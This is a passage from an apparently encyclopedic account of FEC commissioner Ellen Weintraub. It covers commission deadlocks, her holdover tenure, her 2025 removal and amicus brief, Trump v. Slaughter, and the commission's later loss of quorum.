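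A panel ruled in January 2024 that judges could not review the part of the dismissal based on prosecutorial discretion. The full court vacated that judgment in October and agreed to rehear the case, according to the FEC. Sullivan (2025) reported for Law360 that several judges at the February 2025 argument were skeptical of the precedents that had protected such dismissals, while others questioned whether the group had standing to sue. The court had not issued a decision by August 2026. If it allows review, complainants will have much less need for an open file, and Weintraub's objection to the old rule will look stronger, though that wouldn't excuse the hidden votes.

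### Lindenbaum and the fourth vote

The open-file strategy ended at the commission before the appeals court ruled on it. Dara Lindenbaum, a Democratic election lawyer appointed by President Biden, joined in the summer of 2022 and cast the fourth vote to close the stalled cases, some of which dated from 2016. The commissioners had already voted unanimously in June to close the Heritage Action file, after a records request revealed the earlier votes in that case.

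Lindenbaum also voted with the three Republicans on policy. Portside's *A Democrat, Siding With the G.O.P., Is Removing Limits on Political Cash*, a 2024 New York Times article, describes 4–2 decisions that loosened the rules. One let campaigns plan door-to-door canvassing with super PACs, and another let federal candidates raise unlimited money for state ballot measures. Lindenbaum said she was following the law as written and that the FEC should not stretch it to cover conduct it found "bad or icky."

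Tom Moore, Weintraub's former counsel, missed the old stalemate. "When nothing's happening, nothing bad is happening," he said. People who wanted stricter rules could lose an enforcement case to a tie vote, but a tie could also stop the commission from loosening a regulation.

### What the numbers can show

Deadlocks reportedly rose from under 5 percent of enforcement votes in 2006 to over 30 percent in 2016. The increase came before Weintraub's tactics became public, so it can't be blamed on them. It fits Portside's account that Donald McGahn imposed discipline on the Republican bloc after he arrived in 2008. But *Citizens United* and the growth of outside spending also gave commissioners harder questions to disagree about during those years.

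The percentages don't show who was right, because a 3–3 vote counts the same whether three members are ignoring a clear violation or refusing to stretch the law. Counting votes instead of cases can also exaggerate deadlock, since the Heritage Action complaint alone produced at least seven failed votes. A falling deadlock rate doesn't necessarily mean more enforcement. In 2024, when Lindenbaum was often breaking ties, Weintraub noted that the general counsel's office was actively conducting only three investigations.

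In 2023 Weintraub counted 59 allegations against Trump or his committees and said that the FEC's staff had recommended action in about half. The staff recommendations are better evidence than the tied votes, because they came from lawyers outside the two blocs of commissioners. Repeated refusals to follow them would at least need an explanation. But the staff can be wrong about the law, and they evidently did not recommend action on the other half. The total also reflects how often people filed complaints against Trump.

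The count can't show favoritism without a comparison with similar allegations against Democrats. Republican commissioners also blocked an investigation of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and Correct the Record, a super PAC that supported her, which suggests that a narrow view of the law, rather than partisanship, explained at least some of their votes. In July 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that dismissing the complaint was contrary to law, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC v. FEC (Clinton/Correct the Record)*. That ruling supports Weintraub's broader complaint about enforcement.

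### Voter fraud and foreign help

Weintraub's public statements led to a separate dispute over what a commissioner should say. In February 2017 Trump claimed that thousands of people had come by bus from Massachusetts to vote illegally in New Hampshire, a state he had lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. Weintraub called on him to give his evidence to the public and the police. When he repeated the claim in August 2019, Weintraub, then chair, wrote to him asking for evidence again.

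After the first statement, Cause of Action Institute, a conservative oversight group, asked the FEC's inspector general to investigate whether Weintraub had used government resources on something outside the agency's jurisdiction. She answered that commenting on the integrity of federal elections was part of her job.

She was right to ask for evidence, because a president had alleged thousands of crimes without providing it, and a false claim of that kind can damage trust in an election. The objection that this was outside her agency's jurisdiction still has some merit, since states run elections and prosecutors handle illegal voting. A secretly funded fleet of buses might have raised a campaign finance question, but she demanded evidence about the alleged voters. She could speak as an informed official, though her agency had no power to settle the matter.

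Her statement on foreign help was much closer to the FEC's work. In June 2019 Trump told ABC News that he might listen if a foreign government offered damaging information about an opponent. The next day Weintraub posted a reminder that it is illegal to solicit, accept or receive anything of value from a foreign national in connection with an American election. "This is not a novel concept," she wrote. She did not name Trump, but she was clearly responding to him.

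The law does say that, but it is less clear when information counts as a "thing of value." Special counsel Robert Mueller's report, released two months earlier, had noted that no court had applied the term to opposition research volunteered without payment. Weintraub's warning was sound advice for a campaign, but it did not resolve that question.

Caroline Hunter, a Republican commissioner, collected these complaints in Politico Magazine that October. She accused Weintraub of prejudging matters that might come before the FEC and of speaking on subjects outside its remit. The charge of speaking outside the remit fits the New Hampshire statements better, because the FEC would never have decided a case about illegal voters. The warning about foreign help concerned a law the commission enforces, and a case about it could easily reach the FEC, so that warning is more open to the charge of prejudgment.

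Explaining a statute is different from deciding that someone has broken it. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, from a 1970 case about the Federal Trade Commission, an official counts as prejudging a particular case if an observer might think the official had already judged both the facts and the law. A general warning to candidates probably doesn't meet that test.

Hunter's concern about appearances is more persuasive, partly because Weintraub had once acted on a similar concern. She said she recused herself from clients' cases early on because other people would likely doubt her impartiality, not because she doubted it herself. She did not apply that caution to Trump. *Brief of Ellen L. Weintraub as Amicus Curiae* (Weintraub, 2025) cites a statement of reasons she issued in December 2023 in a case against him. Past work for a client is a more concrete conflict than a public view of the law,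 and commissioners could explain very little if every explanation disqualified them. But her repeated public challenges to Trump gave his supporters an understandable reason to doubt her neutrality when she voted on his cases.

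## Holdover service, removal and public role since 2025

Weintraub's term ended on April 30, 2007, and she could still vote on Trump's cases in 2023 only because nobody had replaced her. The statute lets a commissioner whose term has expired stay "until his or her successor has taken office" and sets no time limit. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden each finished a presidential term without filling her seat. She served a little over 22 years in all.

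Congress let presidents reappoint FEC commissioners first appointed before 1998, as Garrett notes. Danny McDonald, a Democrat who served with Weintraub in 2004, stayed for nearly 25 years through repeated appointments. Later appointees, including Weintraub, get only one term, so her long service depended on presidents and senators not replacing her.

Weintraub chaired the commission four times, although the statute, as quoted in LegalFix's *§ 30106. Federal Election Commission*, lets a member chair "only once during any term of office to which such member is appointed." Her only term ran from 2001 to 2007, and she used her turn in 2003. Read literally, the limit does not cover the years after that term, so a holdover may chair repeatedly.

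Her record also roughly fits a stricter reading, in which the limit applies to each six-year period of the seat. Those periods ended in April of 2007, 2013, 2019 and 2025, and each of her four turns as chair began in a different one. But her turns in 2013 and 2019 both ran past April, so this reading works only if a turn counts toward the period in which it started. The literal reading is simpler. Her turn in 2025 also followed the usual order, in which the vice chair becomes chair the following year.

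### The argument that she stayed too long

The commissioners elected Weintraub chair for 2025 by a vote of 4–1, with James Trainor, a Republican, opposed. He promised he would "never be 20 years into a six-year term," the Washington Examiner reported. Trainor was also one of four holdovers among the six commissioners, though his term had expired only in 2023.

In *Ellen Weintraub to Serve as FEC Chair, Again*, a commentary for Bradley Smith's Institute for Free Speech, Donnelly (2024) urged Weintraub to step down, arguing that she was the "one constant" in the commission's years of dysfunction and that newer members had cleared old complaints and reached bipartisan agreements. The claim about newer members has some support, because Dara Lindenbaum's arrival ended the standoff over files that Weintraub had helped keep open. The claim about Weintraub is weaker, because she had already been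 on the commission for more than three years in 2006, when deadlocks were reportedly still below 5 percent of enforcement votes.

The Washington Examiner's 2019 editorial *FEC's Weintraub has long overstayed her welcome* blamed Senate Democrats for never suggesting a successor and Weintraub for lacking "the decency to leave." It argued that Republicans had responded by keeping their own holdovers in place. It also argued that Trump already had a remedy, which was to nominate a Democrat of his own choosing and ask the Republican Senate to confirm that person.

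If the Senate would not vote, presidents could also replace a holdover by recess appointment. President Jimmy Carter did so in October 1978, when he gave the seat of Neil Staebler, an early commissioner, to John McGarry. Staebler sued and lost, according to the FEC's *Staebler v. Carter*. Unlike ordinary nominations, recess appointments have since become much harder to make. In December 2020 a Republican Senate confirmed Shana Broussard, a Democrat nominated by Trump, to a vacant seat and left Weintraub in hers.

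This is a good answer to any suggestion that she held the seat unlawfully. It answers the complaint about Senate Democrats less fully, because presidents by custom wait for Democratic leaders to recommend someone for the party's seats. Obama and Biden did not face that obstacle, and neither replaced her in their combined twelve years in office.

She could also have resigned, but that would not have guaranteed a successor. When the Democrat Ann Ravel left at the end of February 2017, her seat stayed empty until December 2020. From February 2018 to the end of August 2019, the commission had exactly four members and would have lost its quorum if Weintraub had left. That was a strong reason to stay during those 18 months, but it does not explain why she stayed when all six seats were full, as they were in 2024.

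### The removal

Trump removed her without naming a successor. His letter, dated January 31, 2025, reached her on February 6. It was 25 words long by her count and gave no reason. Garrett cites a White House spokesperson's statement that Trump had decided whom he wanted to chair the FEC and that it was not Weintraub. This did not fully explain the letter, because the commissioners elect their own chair and the letter ended her membership as well as her year as chair.

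Weintraub posted the letter on X. "There's a legal way to replace FEC commissioners—this isn't it," she wrote, adding that her habit of stirring up "good trouble" was "not changing anytime soon." The Washington Examiner reported that she also emailed the staff to say she would come in the next day to clean out her office, and concluded that she had given up. That conclusion goes a little too far, since she could leave the building and still dispute the president's right to remove her.

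By February 7 the FEC's website listed her seat as vacant. Trainor, the vice chair, became acting chair. The commission canceled three open meetings, then held one without her on March 27.

Trevor Potter, a Republican former FEC chair who founded the Campaign Legal Center, said such a removal would violate the law and "generations of Supreme Court precedent," according to Axios' *FEC chair says Trump has moved to fire her*. Eleven senators called the removal illegal in a February 12 letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) and asked Trump to nominate a successor instead. They noted that Sean Cooksey's resignation in January had opened a Republican seat, so Trump could have followed the usual practice of nominating a Republican and a Democrat together.

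In a CNN interview the day after she received the letter, Weintraub said she would weigh her options and did not rule out a lawsuit, according to AlterNet's *'Just isn't the way this works'*. She does not appear to have filed one, so no court has ruled on her removal. Members of at least eight other independent agencies sued over their removals, and some won early orders returning them to office, but the Supreme Court put those orders on hold. The same might well have happened to Weintraub if she had sued.

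### Her brief in *DNC v. Trump*

Weintraub made her legal case in a lawsuit over Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on February 18, 2025. The order declared that he and the attorney general would provide "authoritative interpretations of law" for the executive branch, including independent agencies. The Democratic National Committee (DNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees, both former clients of Weintraub, sued on February 28. They feared that the order would let a president decide how the FEC applied the law to his opponents.

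The plaintiffs named the four remaining commissioners as defendants, but not Weintraub. On March 26 she filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which let her argue without becoming a party. The brief still described her as a "government official," almost seven weeks after she had said she would clear out her office.

In the brief, Weintraub first argued that the order defied Congress, which had meant the FEC to be independent of the president. She then challenged her own removal, relying partly on the holdover clause. Because the clause lets a commissioner serve until a successor takes office, she argued, a president who wants to remove a holdover must install a successor, either with the Senate's consent or by recess appointment, and "may not manufacture a third removal option." She said the rule had a practical purpose, since politicians appoint and confirm the people who regulate their campaigns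 and, without holdovers, could stop the regulator from functioning by letting terms run out.

She also argued that the FEC's statute implies for-cause protection, though it has no such clause. This protection lets a president remove an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. She relied on the commission's history and structure, and on a 1993 case in which the D.C. Circuit thought it "likely correct" that presidents could remove commissioners only for good cause. Near the start of the brief, her lawyers quoted this tentative remark without the word "likely," though they restored the word later. For the constitutional point, they cited *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court still recognized an exception for expert commissions balanced between the parties.

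The holdover clause argument is a plausible reading of the text, but "until" can also mark the latest date on which service ends without ruling out an earlier one. In *Swan v. Clinton* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that a holdover on the board that regulates credit unions had no protection from removal, even if members were protected during their terms. President Bill Clinton had a replacement ready in that case, so the ruling did not settle whether a president may leave the seat empty. It still made Weintraub's position weaker than that of an official removed mid-term.

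The Washington Examiner's *Fired Democratic FEC commissioner seeks to punish Trump* described the brief as payback. A good part of the brief did concern Weintraub's own removal, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. But she used it as evidence of what the executive order might mean in practice. That was relevant, because a commissioner who has just seen a colleague dismissed without explanation has reason to hesitate to contradict the president's reading of the law.

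The court did not decide these questions. The government said it had no plans to apply the order to the FEC specifically, and on June 3, 2025, Judge Amir Ali dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had shown no concrete injury. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Democratic National Committee v. Donald J. Trump* reports that he left room for a new challenge if circumstances changed. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Elias Law Group said the dismissal followed government "concessions" that removed any current threat to the FEC's independence, but the outcome did not help Weintraub.

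### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The administration argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, so he can remove the leaders of independent commissions at will and Congress cannot protect them. If that is right, it hardly matters what the FEC's statute implies about removal.

The Supreme Court accepted the core of this argument on June 29, 2026. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, despite a statute that required cause. The justices held 6–3 that this requirement was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution places executive power in a single president, any officer who uses that power must answer to him, and he can therefore remove such officers at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed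 Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the founding generation disagreed about removal far more than the majority acknowledged. She also pointed to more than a century of independent agencies, starting with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

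The Court ruled only on the FTC, but its reasoning probably applies to the FEC too. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and gave as examples writing binding rules and suing in federal court, both of which the FEC does. The FEC has less power than the FTC to decide cases itself, since it generally has to negotiate a settlement or go to court, but that difference seems too small to preserve protection from removal without cause.

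The holdover argument would probably fail as well. A rule that a president cannot remove a commissioner until the Senate confirms a successor would let the Senate block removals. The Court struck down a requirement of Senate consent to removal in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster, and *Slaughter* built on that decision. The comparison is weaker because a president could bypass the Senate with a recess appointment, but he would still have to appoint a successor before he could remove the commissioner.

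Weintraub's best remaining argument is that the FEC is different because it regulates the president's own campaigns. This conflict of interest is why Congress wanted an independent commission after Watergate. But the majority's theory leaves little room for exceptions based on what an agency does. The exception it recognized, for the Federal Reserve, rests on that institution's "distinct historical tradition," whereas the FEC dates only from 1974.

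So her removal was probably lawful under the Constitution as the Court now reads it, although she had a respectable case under the precedents in force when she received the letter. A court could still treat the FEC differently, because the justices declined to define the outer limits of executive power. They also left open whether judges on bodies such as the Tax Court are protected from removal, and how much power a president has over lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint.

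The administration removed other election officials without waiting for further rulings. On July 9, ten days after *Slaughter*, the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, lost its three remaining members. The administration dismissed two by email and allowed the third to resign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026).

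*Slaughter* did not change the four-vote rule or the limit of three commissioners from one party. A president can therefore stop the FEC from acting by removing enough members, but to make it act he needs at least one vote from outside his party. A commissioner who fears dismissal might be easier to persuade.

### The missing quorum

Cooksey left on January 20, 2025, to work for Vice President JD Vance, and Weintraub's removal then reduced the commission from five members to four. She warned in her March brief that one more resignation could leave the commission without a quorum. It lost its quorum five weeks later, when the resignation of Allen Dickerson, another Republican, took effect on April 30, at the end of his term, leaving three members.

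If Weintraub had stayed, the commission would still have had four members after Dickerson left, enough for a quorum until Trainor resigned effective October 3. Her removal therefore accounts for about five months of the shutdown, assuming the others would have left when they did. During those months, every substantive decision would still have needed all four votes, including hers and Trainor's. The commission could have handled routine requests and uncontroversial cases, but it would probably have done little about the disputes that had divided it for years.

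Weintraub had also served on the commission when it lacked a quorum in the first half of 2008. She and the Republican David Mason were the only commissioners then, and they held public discussions of requests for legal advice that they had no power to answer formally. The two remaining commissioners now, Broussard and Lindenbaum, can do even less because both are Democrats. Under an internal rule from 2007, a commission without a quorum may still approve some staffing and administrative matters, but not if all the votes in favor come from one party.

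By early December 2026, the FEC had gone 19 months without a quorum; the longest earlier gap was about nine months. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting and about a third were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. With only two commissioners, the agency also can't defend itself in court on the merits. In April 2026, its lawyers told a court in the *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that they had no authority to litigate a complaint against it. Weintraub had once withheld her vote to keep the agency out of court, but only in selected cases.

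Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on February 11, 2026, but the Senate Rules Committee did not hold a hearing for them until November. It approved them on a party-line vote on December 1, and the full Senate was expected to vote on them on the evening of December 7, in a package of more than 100 nominees. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement from the political reform group Issue One, welcomed the restored quorum that day, before the vote. Republicans had a reason to hurry because Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

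If confirmed, Stow and Woodson would take the seats that Trainor and Dickerson left, according to *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*, a note from Weintraub's old law firm, Perkins Coie. Weintraub's seat would stay empty, and the commission would have two Democrats and two Republicans, all of whom would have to agree before it could open an investigation.

### Work outside the commission

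In June 2025 Weintraub became a fellow at End Citizens United, a political action committee that supports Democratic candidates and campaigns to tighten limits on political money and reverse the *Citizens United* decision. The group was also suing the FEC over the Rick Scott complaints, on which she had voted as a commissioner. She has also written for the Guardian.

Weintraub took the fellowship after she had left office, though people who already thought her partisan could still see it as confirmation. Her former colleagues' moves were at least as political. Cooksey went to work for a Republican vice president, and Trainor ran unsuccessfully for Congress in Texas. The parties choose commissioners largely from their own lawyers and aides, which helps explain why many return to political work.
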